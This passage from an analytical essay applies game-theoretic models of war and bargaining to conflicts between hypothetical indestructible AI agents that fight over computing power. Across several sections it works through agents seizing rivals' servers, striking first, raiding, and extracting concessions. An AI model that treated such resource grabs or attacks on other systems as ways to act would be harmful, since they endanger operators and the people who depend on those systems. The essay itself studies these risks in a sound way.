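Houba and Wen also found that delaying an agreement can benefit both sides when one is more patient. Suppose A, with a discount factor of 0.8, and B, with 0.95, live peacefully on an income of 0.5 each for five periods, then agree that A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.75. This is worth about 0.42 to A and 0.69 to B, so both prefer it to an immediate split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. A gets more in the early periods, which it cares about most, and B gets more later. They have to delay the agreement to do this because, in the model, an agreement fixes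 the shares forever. If a contract could change the shares over time, they could sign it on the first day.

### Would the agents talk their way out?

Partway through the 30-period fight, A and B can both see that splitting the income equally now would be better than carrying on. If they can talk to each other, it seems strange that they wouldn't agree to split it.

In a sense the agents can already talk, because the proposer could offer an equal split in any period. It doesn't, because it expects the other agent to respond by holding out for three quarters. A separate message channel won't help if the agents expect the same response to a message. Talking helps only if each agent takes "let's both forget the plan" as a real invitation to settle.

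Some game theorists build this into their definition of a believable equilibrium. Roughly, an equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if the two sides never reach a point where both would rather switch to another available equilibrium. Definitions differ on which alternatives count as available. The 30-period fight fails this test in its first period because both sides would prefer the peaceful equilibrium.

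The threats behind the fight are also open to doubt. To hold A to a low share, B has to attack whenever A refuses an offer, and the attack costs each of them a period's income. If they always agreed to call off such attacks, each would get 0.5 in every period without a deal, no matter who had refused an offer. Busch and Wen's result for fixed payoffs would then apply, and each side would get exactly 0.5.

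This is a good reason to doubt that agents who communicate well would get stuck in Slantchev's war, but it assumes that they can agree on what to switch to. With 30 periods of fighting ahead, any division that gives each side more than 0.273 is better for both than following the plan. But A and B would each like 0.7. Both want to stop fighting, but they still have to bargain over the terms, and each may worry that the first to suggest an equal split will get less.

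The ability to renegotiate can also weaken threats that keep the peace. Dekel and Farrell (1990), in *One-Sided Patience with One-Sided Communication Does Not Justify Stackelberg Equilibrium*, consider a patient player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. They argue that if she can choose the equilibrium, she can presumably change her choice later, so she can't get the outcome a firm commitment would have given her. Something similar could happen between two agents. In Slantchev's model, nobody gains directly from attacking, so the agents lose nothing by always forgiving each other. But if A could profit by seizing B's servers, it might hold back only because it expected B to retaliate. It would have less reason to hold back if it knew it could talk B out of retaliating.

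Not all game theorists accept that rational players will end up in an equilibrium that is better for everyone. In a study of bargaining with simultaneous offers, Deckel applied a different standard, called stability. When the players were patient enough, every stable outcome was worse for both than some other subgame perfect equilibrium. He took this as a reason to doubt focusing on the equilibria that everyone prefers, as work on renegotiation-proofness does.

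AI agents that could make binding promises, each conditional on the other's, might not have to rely on how the other reacts to a peace offer. Without such promises, it would still help if just one agent were known never to raise its demands when its rival offers to stop. If B is known to be like this, A can safely offer an equal split in its first proposal, and B will accept because 0.5 now is better than anything it would get by fighting.

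## Which kinds of uncertainty still lead to fighting?

Unlike the agents in Slantchev's war, most real agents would have something to learn about each other. An indestructible agent knows it will survive a fight, but it may be unsure of its rival's strength (how many servers the rival could take) or resolve (how long the rival would put up with losses before giving in).

Doubt about an opponent's strength is much more dangerous than doubt about how far it will go. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) illustrates the two kinds of doubt with two crises. In the 1930s, British officials knew fairly well how Germany was armed but not how far Hitler would go. In 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

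### Doubt about resolve

Suppose A and B dispute a pool of computing power of size 1, and both know that a fight would leave each with half of it on average. Neither knows how much the other would lose by fighting. An arbitrator proposes that each take half. A accepts, because a fight would get it the same half minus its own losses, and B accepts for the same reason. This holds however large the losses are and whatever either agent believes about the other's. Fey and Ramsay use this argument to prove that if both sides know how strong each is, some procedure guarantees peace.

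Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, note that the probability of winning a war outright can equally well be read as the expected division of the prize after a war. This reading suits agents that survive every fight.

But the agents might not use the peaceful procedure. Suppose A makes one final offer, and they fight if B refuses. A knows its own cost of fighting, a, but knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and C. If A offers B half the pool minus d, B refuses whenever its cost is below d, which happens with probability d/C. Compared with an even split, A gains d if B accepts and loses a if B refuses, so its average gain is (1 − d/C)d − (d/C)a. If a is less than C, this is largest when d = (C − a)/2, so A's best offer leads to a fight with probability (1 − a/C)/2.

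With C = 0.2 and a = 0.1, A offers 0.45, and B refuses a quarter of the time. A gets 0.5125 on average, slightly more than the arbitrator would have given it. A therefore gains by risking a fight, although both agents would prefer an even split to any fight that follows. Baliga and Sjöström show that no other procedure could give A more than the final offer does, in a version where B's cost takes one of two values. An agent that can make a final offer would therefore turn the arbitrator down.

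If both agents become twice as hard to hurt, so that C = 0.1 and a = 0.05, A offers 0.475 and B still refuses a quarter of the time. The chance of a fight depends only on the ratio of a to C, so shrinking all the costs in proportion makes fights less damaging but no rarer. Uneven changes do affect how often the agents fight. If A alone becomes impossible to hurt, the chance of a fight rises from a quarter to a half. If only B's range of costs is halved, A has as much to lose as the most vulnerable B, so it offers an even split.

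A's gamble also depends on a refusal leading straight to war. Leventoğlu and Tarar let B reply with a counteroffer and let either side start a war at any point. If B is patient enough, then in some equilibria a resolved B turns down a low offer, asks for more and gets it without a fight. They compare this to the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany demanded the entire French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco. After several rounds of offers, Germany settled for considerably less without fighting.

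Leventoğlu and Tarar's model still has equilibria in which a low offer leads to war, but they consider these less plausible when B is patient. Agents that exchange offers in milliseconds and expect to run for years should be patient enough. An agent whose developers plan to retire it next week may not be, just as Leventoğlu and Tarar expect more trouble from leaders who are about to lose power.

Resolved agents have a reason to prefer procedures that risk a fight. Fey and Ramsay prove that a procedure that never leads to war must give an agent the same amount on average whether or not it is resolved. Otherwise, every agent would act as if it were resolved, because doing so would carry no risk. An agent can therefore profit from its resolve only where a fight is possible.

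### Doubt about strength

Suppose B may have found a way into some of A's servers. In a fight, B would get 0.7 of the pool on average if it has, and 0.4 if it hasn't. A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is strong, meaning that it has found a way in. Each agent would lose 0.05 by fighting.

A strong B accepts no less than 0.65, while a weak B accepts 0.35. If A offers 0.65, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.35. If A offers 0.35, a weak B accepts and leaves A with 0.65, but a strong B fights and leaves A with 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. The low offer therefore gives A an average of 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.37. This is more than the 0.35 A keeps with the high offer, so A makes the low offer and they fight 70% of the time.

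If each agent instead lost 0.1 in a fight, a strong B would accept 0.6, leaving A with 0.4. The low offer would be worth only 0.35 to A, so A would make the higher offer and avoid a fight. A switches to the higher offer when the agents' combined losses from a fight reach about 0.13. Better defences that halved those losses from 0.2 to 0.1 would therefore cause fights in 70% of such disputes, where before there were none.

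If fighting reduces the agents' combined payoff by 0.1, a different procedure could still keep the peace, with an arbitrator proposing 0.65 for B and 0.35 for A. B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A prefers 0.35 to the 0.34 it would expect from fighting a B of unknown strength. However, if fighting reduces each agent's payoff by only 0.03, a strong B insists on at least 0.67. That leaves A with at most 0.33, less than the 0.36 it could expect from fighting, so no single division is acceptable to both A and a strong B.

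If the division depended on how strong B is, a weak B would claim to be strong. Making that claim therefore has to carry some risk of a fight. The last column of this table uses Baliga and Sjöström's formula for the lowest chance of fighting that any procedure can achieve.

| Total cost of a fight | Chance of a fight if A makes a final offer | Chance of a fight under any procedure |
|---|---|---|
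| 0.20 | 0 | can be 0 |
| 0.10 | 70% | can be 0 |
| 0.06 | 70% | at least 44% |
| 0.03 | 70% | at least 61% |

Making agents harder to hurt can therefore make them fight more often. But each fight also does less harm, so they don't necessarily lose more overall. When A makes a final offer, the average loss is 0 if the harm from a fight is 0.2, 0.07 if it is 0.1, and 0.021 if it is 0.03. In this example, the average loss is highest when the harm is just low enough for A to take the gamble.

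### Why no cleverer procedure helps

Fey and Ramsay use a standard tool called the revelation principle to prove results about every procedure, including ones that nobody has invented. For any procedure, with all its offers, threats and messages, we can imagine a go-between that asks each agent how strong it is and then plays the equilibrium strategy for an agent of that strength. If B could gain by lying to the go-between, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting like an agent of a different strength, which is impossible in equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which the agents tell the truth, so it's enough to study those.

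If a bargaining procedure never leads to war, nothing discourages B from exaggerating its strength. B must then get the same share on average however strong it is, and that share must be large enough that even the strongest possible B would accept it. When the losses from fighting are small, this leaves too little for A to accept.

*Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much of the prize a fight would destroy. Suppose the strongest possible A expects to win 60% of the time, because B is probably weaker, and the strongest possible B expects the same. Together, they want 120% of what a fight would leave. A peaceful division can satisfy both only if a fight would destroy at least a sixth of the prize. If it would destroy more than half, both sides always prefer an even split to fighting.

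Bester and Wärneryd's result holds even if the two sides can sign binding contracts, so being able to keep promises isn't enough to solve this problem. They also show that, under the reasonable assumption that extra strength brings diminishing returns, peace is easier to guarantee when each side has better information about the other. AI agents might have unusual ways of providing that information, if they were willing to disclose their strength.

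Surprisingly, they find that peace is harder to guarantee when both sides are probably weak. An agent that expects a weak opponent expects to do well by fighting, so it demands more. If the chance that B is strong falls from 70% to 20% in the example with A and B, no procedure can guarantee peace unless a fight costs at least 0.24 in total, up from 0.09. Fights could still become rarer, because only a strong B ever has to fight and B is now less likely to be strong.

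An outsider can sometimes prevent a fight by subsidizing a settlement. When a fight costs 0.06 in total, a strong B needs 0.67 and A needs 0.36, which adds up to 0.03 more than the prize is worth. Anyone who added that 0.03 could guarantee peace, and a company that owned the disputed servers might find it cheap. But Fey and Ramsay warn that when fighting costs little, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

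### When both sides have secrets

Baliga and Sjöström describe a case in which secrecy on both sides makes matters considerably worse. Each agent's strength is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only that agent knows it. Each agent holds half the pool. A fight between equals leaves the division unchanged on average, while the strongest possible agent would take everything from the weakest. Suppose that a fight reduces each agent's payoff by 0.05, and that either agent can start one but they don't negotiate.

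An agent A with a strength of 0.5 would gain nothing by attacking an average B. But if B attacks, they fight whatever A does, so A's decision matters only if B stays peaceful. B is more likely to stay peaceful if it is weak, and A would gain by attacking a weak B. B reasons the same way, which makes peaceful agents look even weaker. In equilibrium, only agents with a strength below 0.2 hold back, and there is a fight 96% of the time.

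The market for used cars can break down for the same reason. A buyer who knows that owners of good cars tend to keep them will offer less, so even more of those owners keep their cars. Negotiation could help the agents, but by Baliga and Sjöström's formula, no negotiating procedure could bring the chance of a fight below 40%.

An agent would regret some of these fights before they began. An agent with a strength of 0.25 attacks, but it would prefer peace if it found out that its rival was also about to attack, because the rival would probably be stronger. It can't safely ask for peace, because that would reveal its weakness and make the rival keener to fight.

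All of these results about strength allow for agents that survive, since they only require the expected division after a fight to depend on how strong each side is. But they also assume that this division is final. If the loser can fight again later, the gains from a successful attack are worth less, and an agent would have less reason to risk attacking. Fey and Ramsay argue that their conclusions still hold if a fight can be indecisive and lead to more bargaining, but they assume some chance of a decisive result.

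### Holding out until the other gives in

When indestructible agents can hurt each other but can't take anything by force, a fight between them is a war of attrition. In the simplest version, the prize is worth 1 to each agent and goes to whichever holds out longer. Each loses 0.1 per period of fighting, neither discounts the future, and both know all of this.

If B knew exactly when A would quit, B would either outlast A or quit immediately. So in the symmetric equilibrium, where both use the same strategy, neither can be predictable, and each gives in at random at a rate of 0.1 per period. At that rate, the average gain from holding out a little longer equals the loss, so an agent is always indifferent between continuing and quitting.

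Either agent may quit, so the fight ends at a combined rate of 0.2 per period and lasts five periods on average. Together the agents use up 0.2 per period, so the average fight uses up 1, the entire prize. On average, each agent gains nothing, the same as if it had given in at the start. If they could have split the prize evenly, each would have gained 0.5.

Making the agents harder to hurt doesn't reduce the waste. If fighting costs each of them only 0.01 per period, they give in at a tenth of the previous rate, and the fight lasts 50 periods and still uses up the whole prize. (There are also equilibria in which one agent is sure to hold out and the other gives in immediately, so that they waste nothing.)

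The random quitting is hard to take literally, and it has an odd consequence. Suppose only B becomes harder to hurt, so that its loss from fighting falls to 0.05 per period. For B to remain indifferent between continuing and quitting, A must give in half as often, so B quits first two thirds of the time even though it is better protected.

Private resolve explains more convincingly why an agent would be unpredictable. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) studies a war of attrition in which each agent knows how much it values the prize but not how much its rival does. In one example, each agent's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each period of fighting lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1. If both use the same strategy, an agent that values the prize at 0.5 quits after about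 2 periods. An agent that values it at 0.9 holds out for 14 periods, and one that values it at 0.99 holds out for 36.

Each agent now has a definite quitting time that its rival can't predict. As the fight continues, each learns that the other is more resolved than it first seemed, because a less resolved agent would have quit by now. An agent that values the prize at 0.9 may lose 1.4 trying to win it. It's willing to go on because quitting wouldn't recover what it has already lost. On average, the two agents together lose half of what the prize is worth to the winner.

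This is only one of infinitely many equilibria. In another, an A that values the prize at 0.5 holds out for about 2.9 periods, while a B with the same value quits after 1.2. A holds out longer only because both expect it to. As in Slantchev's model, a fight is possible, but the theory doesn't predict how it will go.

Game theorists often narrow down the possible equilibria by adding a small chance that an agent will never give in. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that this leaves a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit on how much an agent could value the prize. That limit may not exist for agents that are hard to hurt. Behavior in the model depends on the value of the prize relative to the cost of fighting, so an agent that hardly notices an attack behaves like one that values the prize enormously. If the agents can't assume that an attack would bother a rival by at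 least some minimum amount, the proof's condition isn't met.

A deadline works better. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero report a 2025 result by Myatt that setting a final date for the fight leaves only one equilibrium. As the date moves further into the future, the agent that seems weaker gives in immediately. An operator that could credibly promise to stop a fight on a given day, even a distant one, might therefore prevent most of the fighting.

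### When resolve acts like strength

Fey and Ramsay's guarantee for cases where agents are uncertain about each other's resolve assumes that resolve doesn't affect what a fight would achieve. In a war of attrition it does, because the more resolved agent wins. Whether the two agents would accept an even split instead of fighting depends on how resolved they expect each other to be.

Suppose again that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An agent that values the prize at v can expect v²/2 from the symmetric war of attrition and v/2 from an even split. The split is better for every agent except the most resolved one (v = 1), which is indifferent, so all of them should be willing to accept it.

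Now suppose most agents don't care much about the prize, so that the average value is 0.3 while the highest is still 1. The most resolved agent expects its rival to give in early, and the fight is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to it, so it would refuse an even split worth 0.5. This assumes that its refusal wouldn't change how the rival fights. A rival that took the refusal as a sign of resolve might give in even sooner. The most resolved agent refuses for much the same reason that Bester and Wärneryd found peace harder to guarantee when both sides are probably weak.

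The distinction between resolve and strength is less reassuring for indestructible agents than for states. If a fight can end only when one side gives up, an agent's willingness to keep fighting partly determines what it can win.

### Why learning by fighting can take so long

Wagner suggested that limited fighting works like an experiment. If so, we might expect agents that can bargain during a fight to settle quickly, once they have learned what they need to know.

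This is roughly right when A is unsure only about B's resolve and a fight's expected result doesn't depend on it. Baliga and Sjöström draw on the economist Ronald Coase's idea about a seller who can cut prices as often as he likes. His customers know he will soon lower his prices, so they wait, and he has to start low. Similarly, A would rather offer the least that even the most resolved B would accept than keep fighting. B knows this and holds out for a better offer. If A can make offers in quick succession, it makes the generous one almost immediately.

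When A is unsure how strong B is, it can have a good reason not to raise its offer. In the example where a fight reduces each agent's payoff by 0.03, meeting a strong B's demand leaves A with 0.33, but A expects 0.36 from fighting, so its refusal isn't a bluff. If A gave in after an hour of fighting, a weak B would willingly fight for an hour to get the same deal.

With these numbers, A prefers to pay only once it's more than 80% sure that B is strong. It therefore needs evidence that a weak B can't easily fake, such as the results of attacks. Suppose a strong B repels four attacks out of five and a weak B repels three out of five. If B repels two in a row, A's estimate that B is strong goes from 70% to about 81%, and A becomes willing to settle. But if A had started at 20%, B would have had to repel ten in a row. A strong B that failed to stop one of them through bad luck would have to fight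 for even longer. (A full model would also let the value of fighting on change as the fight went on.)

Baliga and Sjöström's survey describes three models of such wars. The first, by the political scientist Robert Powell in 2004, divides a war into battles of fixed length and lets the uninformed side make a series of offers before each one. Powell found that the sides may not settle quickly if one has private information about its strength. Fearon and Jin in 2021, and Baliga and Sjöström in 2022, made the battles as short as the interval between offers and then let that interval shrink towards zero. They found that the war could still last a long time, so the delay doesn't depend on each battle taking a fixed amount of time.

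AI agents that could exchange a thousand offers a second might therefore fight for just as long as agents that exchanged one a day. However fast the offers come, A gets more evidence about B's strength only from more fighting, unless B has another way to prove it.

Powell's result doesn't carry over directly to agents that can't be destroyed, because strength in his model is a side's chance of avoiding collapse during a battle, and an indestructible agent never collapses. In the survey's explanation of why wars last, the uninformed side also keeps fighting because it hopes to win on the battlefield. But the reasoning doesn't seem to depend on anyone collapsing. It requires that A do better against a weak B than a strong one, and that the results of the fighting show which one A is facing. Agents that can seize and hold each other's servers would meet both conditions. Agents that can only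 hurt each other have no battlefield victory to hope for, so the war of attrition is probably a better guide to their behavior.

Even a fight that shows both sides who is stronger may not prevent another one for long. Baliga and Sjöström point out that beliefs about strength can diverge again after a period of peace and lead to new crises and wars. This might take decades between states, but an AI agent's strength could change with every software update. Since no war removes either agent, the two might have to find out repeatedly who is stronger.

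## Does fear of a rival's growing power still lead to war?

An agent may prefer to fight now, even if it knows exactly how strong both sides are, because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Suppose B is about to install an update that will let it take far more from A by force. A knows that B will then want to revise whatever they agree on today.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that research on war has focused too heavily on uncertainty. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany, hoping to find out what would satisfy Hitler. The more Britain learned, the surer it became that he wanted more than it was willing to give. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle to peace, learning more about him should have made peace more likely. Powell accepts that Hitler may have expected Britain to back down over Poland in 1939, but by the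 summer of 1940 Hitler was attacking Britain because it had stood firm.

### How a shift in power prevents a deal

In Powell's account, two sides divide an income in every period, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can use force to lock in a share of all future income, but doing so wastes some of that income. One side is weak now but will soon be strong.

A side that is weak now but growing stronger can prevent an attack only by offering its rival at least as much as the rival could lock in by force. It can hand over all of today's income and promise more later. But once it is strong, it won't accept less than it could get by fighting, so its rival won't believe a promise to accept less. If everything it can credibly offer is worth less than what the rival can lock in today, the rival attacks.

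Powell turns this into a condition. Two sides will fight if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains of the total income after subtracting what each side could lock in by fighting. He uses it to explain three kinds of war that Fearon had listed separately:

- In a preventive war, one side attacks to stop the other from growing stronger.
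- In a pre-emptive war, one side attacks because it fears that the other is about to. By talking instead of attacking, it would give the other side the chance to strike first, which shifts power in the same way as a new weapon.
- Some wars are about things that confer power, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Here the concession itself causes the shift.

In each case, a side fights because it can lock in something it would otherwise lose. Powell's formulas assume that a war eliminates one side, so the winner keeps its gains forever. An agent that can't eliminate its rival may not be able to lock in much.

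### Preventive war

Suppose A and B share an income of 1 per period and have a discount factor of 0.9, so all the income from now on is worth 10. A war costs each of them 0.5. A's share of power, meaning the share of the income that a war would give it on average, is 0.7 now but will drop to 0.4 next period and stay there.

If victory is final, attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5 to A. In peace, B can offer A at most the entire income this period, which is 1. From the next period on, B could get 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 by fighting, so it won't leave A with more than 4.5. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05 to A, and A attacks because this is less than 6.5.

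Powell's condition gives the same answer. B can lock in 2.5 by fighting now or 5.5 by fighting next period, which is worth 4.95 today. The shift in power is therefore 2.45, which is larger than the bargaining surplus of 10 − 6.5 − 2.5 = 1. If B could commit to giving A 0.7 of the income forever, A would get 7 and B would get 3, and both would be better off than after a war.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's share of power fell from 0.7 to 0.4 in five equal steps, B could give A the whole income until the fall was complete. That would be worth about 6.75 to A, so A wouldn't attack. With four steps, it would be worth only 6.39, and A would attack. B might therefore keep the peace by installing its update in stages, if A could check that B was doing so.

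Now suppose the loser of a war recovers after k periods. Until then, A gets 0.7 of the income on average. Afterwards, A's prospects are worth 4.5, as if there had been no war. This assumes that the loser recovers all at once and that the war doesn't change how strong B eventually becomes. War is then worth 6.5 − 2.5 × 0.9ᵏ to A.

| Periods until the loser recovers | Value of war to A | Most that A can get from peace |
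|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 5.05 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 5.05 |
| 5 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| 6 | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| 10 | 5.63 | 5.05 |
| Never | 6.50 | 5.05 |

War is worthwhile only if the loser needs at least six periods to recover. The example slightly understates the value of peace to A, because it lets B threaten A with a permanent victory in later periods. If B's victories were also temporary, A could insist on better peace terms, and war would be worthwhile only if the loser needed at least seven periods to recover.

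Indestructibility doesn't rule out preventive war, because the incentive to attack depends on how long the effects of a victory last. Rivals have little reason to attack an agent early if it can restore its files and computing power within a day. But an agent that survives as a backup and needs years to regain its accounts and machines is nearly as tempting a target as one they could destroy.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, make the related complaint that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, unless the war obliterates one side. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended while both sides could still fight. If a coming shift in power caused the war, and the shift is still coming when the war ends, it's unclear why the two sides could make peace then but not before. The example partly answers this by showing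 that a war can postpone the shift for long enough to be worthwhile, which is the most that indestructible agents can hope for.

### Striking first

Suppose A and B are evenly matched, but whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning everything, and a war destroys a tenth of the prize. Striking first is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the prize to either of them. No division can give both that much, so at least one of them will want to attack. If the first attacker's chance were only 55%, striking first would be worth just under 0.5, and an even split would keep the peace.

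Leventoğlu and Slantchev doubt that surprise often decides an entire war. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor in 1941, and Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, but neither attack decided the war that followed. Surprise is more likely to decide a single battle, so they model war as a series of battles in which the two sides can negotiate before each one.

Suppose A and B each hold 7 units of computing power, and each loses 1 unit in a battle. A surprise attack has a 20% chance of destroying the victim, in which case the attacker takes the 12 units that remain. If the attack fails, the two settle with 6 units each. By attacking, A can expect an average of 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 units, slightly more than the 7 it has in peace. B reasons the same way, so they fight.

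If neither destroys the other, the battle leaves them with 6 units each. Another surprise attack would be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, which is no better than peace, so they can stop fighting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev explain wars that end in a settlement this way, with fighting destroying resources until too little is left to make a surprise attack worthwhile.

In this model, the only incentive to attack is the chance of destroying the victim. If A can't destroy B, a surprise attack leaves A with 6 units instead of 7, so A has no reason to attack. A might still capture some of B's remaining 6 units, but with a 20% chance of success, it would have to capture more than 5 of them and keep them permanently to come out ahead. If a small raid were certain to succeed, though, capturing more than 1 unit would leave A better off.

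B could try to deter small raids by threatening a long war, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev explain why A might not believe the threat. Once the raid is over, both agents would rather settle than keep fighting, and A knows this before it attacks. Indestructible agents may therefore have less to fear from an all-out surprise attack than from repeated thefts too small to be worth a war.

The advantage of striking first can also make a peaceful agent attack out of fear. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. A few agents will attack whatever happens, and the others can't tell which ones. The most nervous of the others attack to protect themselves, which gives the rest more to fear.

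Suppose an agent that attacks loses between 0 and 0.25, with every value equally likely, and only that agent knows how much it would lose. An agent that waits loses 0.3 if it suffers a surprise attack. If 5% of agents always attack, waiting carries an expected loss of 0.015, so agents that would lose less than that by attacking also attack. This raises the chance of an attack to about 11%, which leads more agents to attack out of fear and raises the chance to 17%, and so on until everyone attacks. If backups reduce the loss from a surprise attack to 0.1, the chance stops rising at about 8%.

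Backups should also make false alarms less dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström note that when a quick response is crucial, a faulty warning system can start a war because nobody has time to check the warning. An agent that knows it will survive a first strike with most of its power has time to find out whether an attack really happened.

### Fighting to stop paying for defence

Keeping the peace can be expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of staying ready to do more damage to the Soviet Union than it could do to the United States. He worried that if this went on indefinitely, the expense would drive the country into war or some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate reason for war, because even when power isn't shifting, a side may attack if it would rather pay for one war than for deterrence forever.

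Suppose A and B each receive 0.5 per period and spend 0.1 on defence. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth 4 to each. If they fight a final war that costs each 0.5, each has an even chance of winning the whole income of 1 per period and never paying for defence again. The war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to each, so both prefer it to peace.

In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) also find that evenly matched countries will attack each other to avoid future arms costs if war is cheap enough. If war is somewhat more expensive, it is possible in every period but never certain. Two heavily armed countries would rather not fight, so each is tempted to save money by arming less. But if one arms too little, the other can gain by attacking.

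In Jackson and Morelli's model, the loser of a war can keep some of its resources and need not be destroyed, but it never fights again because the model ends after one war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, similarly argue that war can be attractive because it can bring a permanent advantage over an opponent. This motive for war therefore depends on permanently disarming a rival, which is impossible if the rival is indestructible.

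A would have to pay for its defence whenever B could threaten it, so defeating B would save something only for as long as B stayed disarmed. In the example, the agents together spend 0.2 per period on defence, and a war costs them 1 in total. After discounting, six periods without defence spending save 0.94 and seven save 1.04, so a war is worth fighting only if the loser stays disarmed for at least seven periods. In that case, the agents would have the same reason to fight again each time the loser finished rearming.

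Some of this spending may be what makes an agent indestructible. Keeping and guarding copies in several countries costs money, and an agent needs those copies for as long as it has a dangerous rival. Even after a victory, the agent has to keep paying for them if the rival still exists.

### Concessions that make a rival stronger

King Ethelred of England paid Danish invaders to leave him alone, and the money made them a bigger threat. Baliga and Sjöström call this problem Ethelred's trap. It could easily arise between AI agents, because computing power is both what they want and what they would fight with. If one agent gives a rival some of its machines to avoid a fight, the rival can use them to demand more.

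*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) shows that if power rises smoothly with holdings, and A asks for a small enough number of machines, giving them up is at least as good for B as fighting. B loses a little power with each concession, but it also avoids the losses from a war for another period.

Suppose A and B each hold half the machines, and each would win a final war with a probability equal to its share. The machines produce a total income of 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so all current and future income is worth 10. A war costs B 0.5, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to B. If B instead lets A take another 0.005 of the machines, B receives 0.495 this period and can fight next period for 4.95 − 0.5 = 4.45. Waiting is therefore worth 0.495 + 0.9 × 4.45 = 4.5, the same as fighting now, so B lets A take them.

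A can repeat this demand in every period and have everything after 100 periods without a war, so peace does B little good in the end. Schelling called this gradual encroachment "salami tactics". Fearon assumes that A takes a slice each time and leaves B to decide whether to fight. If B had more say in the bargaining, A might not be able to take as much.

Whether A keeps making demands until B has nothing left depends on how much extra power A gets from each additional machine. Suppose a 10-point increase in A's share of the machines raises its chance of winning by only 5 points. Then, from almost any starting point, A ends up with 60% and B with 40%. B's power shrinks more slowly than its holdings, so it becomes more willing to fight for what remains.

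If the same increase raises A's chance of winning by 20 points, the outcome depends on A's starting share of the machines. A eventually takes them all if it starts with more than 45%, but if it starts with less, it has to keep making concessions until it has almost nothing. An early lead in computing power could therefore matter a great deal, even between agents that never fight.

Fearon's main model assumes that a war eliminates one of the two sides. He also mentions a version closer to a war between indestructible agents, in which war only changes how the disputed good is divided and the two sides then go on bargaining. He reports very similar results for this version, from work still in progress at the time.

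### When power jumps

The peaceful result fails if a small concession can make a rival much stronger. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river or a mountain range. A state that gains a foothold on the far side may suddenly find it much easier to conquer the rest.

Suppose A and B have 50 machines each and earn 5 each, but a war would give A 60% of the total income on average. If war costs each side 0.5, A can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 from fighting. That's more than the 5 it earns now, so it demands another machine. B can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 from fighting.

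If the extra machine would raise A's share in a war only from 60% to 61%, B should hand it over. B would get 0.49 this period and could get 3.4 by fighting in the next, so conceding would be worth 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.55. But suppose that with 51 machines, A could run a program that raised its share to 75%. B could then get only 2 by fighting in the next period, and conceding would be worth 0.49 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.29, so B would fight rather than give up a single machine.

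The size of the jump needed to cause war depends partly on who makes the offers. Powell considers very patient sides and a war that destroys a fixed fraction of all future income. If the side that wants more also makes all the offers, even a tiny jump can lead to war, because that side will later claim all the income saved by avoiding war and its rival gains nothing by waiting. If the threatened side makes the offers, it can keep some of that income. If war would destroy a tenth of the income, the jump then has to exceed 0.11 to cause war.

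B might avoid the problem by paying A in something that doesn't add to A's power. In the example, B could keep all 50 of its machines and give A 0.06 of the income each period. A would get 5.6, which is better than fighting, and B would get 4.4. Neither agent would have to trust the other's promises, because A would still be strong enough to attack if B stopped paying. But this works only if A can't spend the payments on more machines.

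B's reason to fight also depends on what a war would achieve. If the war left A with 60 machines, A could still run its new program, and B would have fought for nothing. Fighting is worthwhile for B only if it has a reasonable chance of keeping A below 51 machines for a long time.

### Would an AI agent's power grow smoothly?

Agents can transfer computing power in very small amounts, but the abilities it gives them may not grow as steadily. Progress in AISI's self-replication tests was rapid but still took several generations of models. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, difficulty combining the steps held the small models back.

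Small improvements can add up quickly when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack on a rival requires ten steps in a row. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%. To the rival, the agent could seem to go from harmless to dangerous quite suddenly.

This rise is steep, but it isn't a jump in Fearon's sense. If A becomes stronger because B is giving it machines, A can ask for fewer at a time, so that each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The advantage from a newly discovered flaw in B's defences can't be split up this way, since A either knows about the flaw or doesn't. The advantage from a program that needs a minimum number of machines to run may also be indivisible.

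If A becomes stronger through its own software updates, smaller concessions don't solve the problem. A has to compensate B before the shift in power is complete, and it can only hand over what it earns in the meantime. If an update takes effect overnight, A can hand over only one night's income, no matter how many offers the agents exchange.

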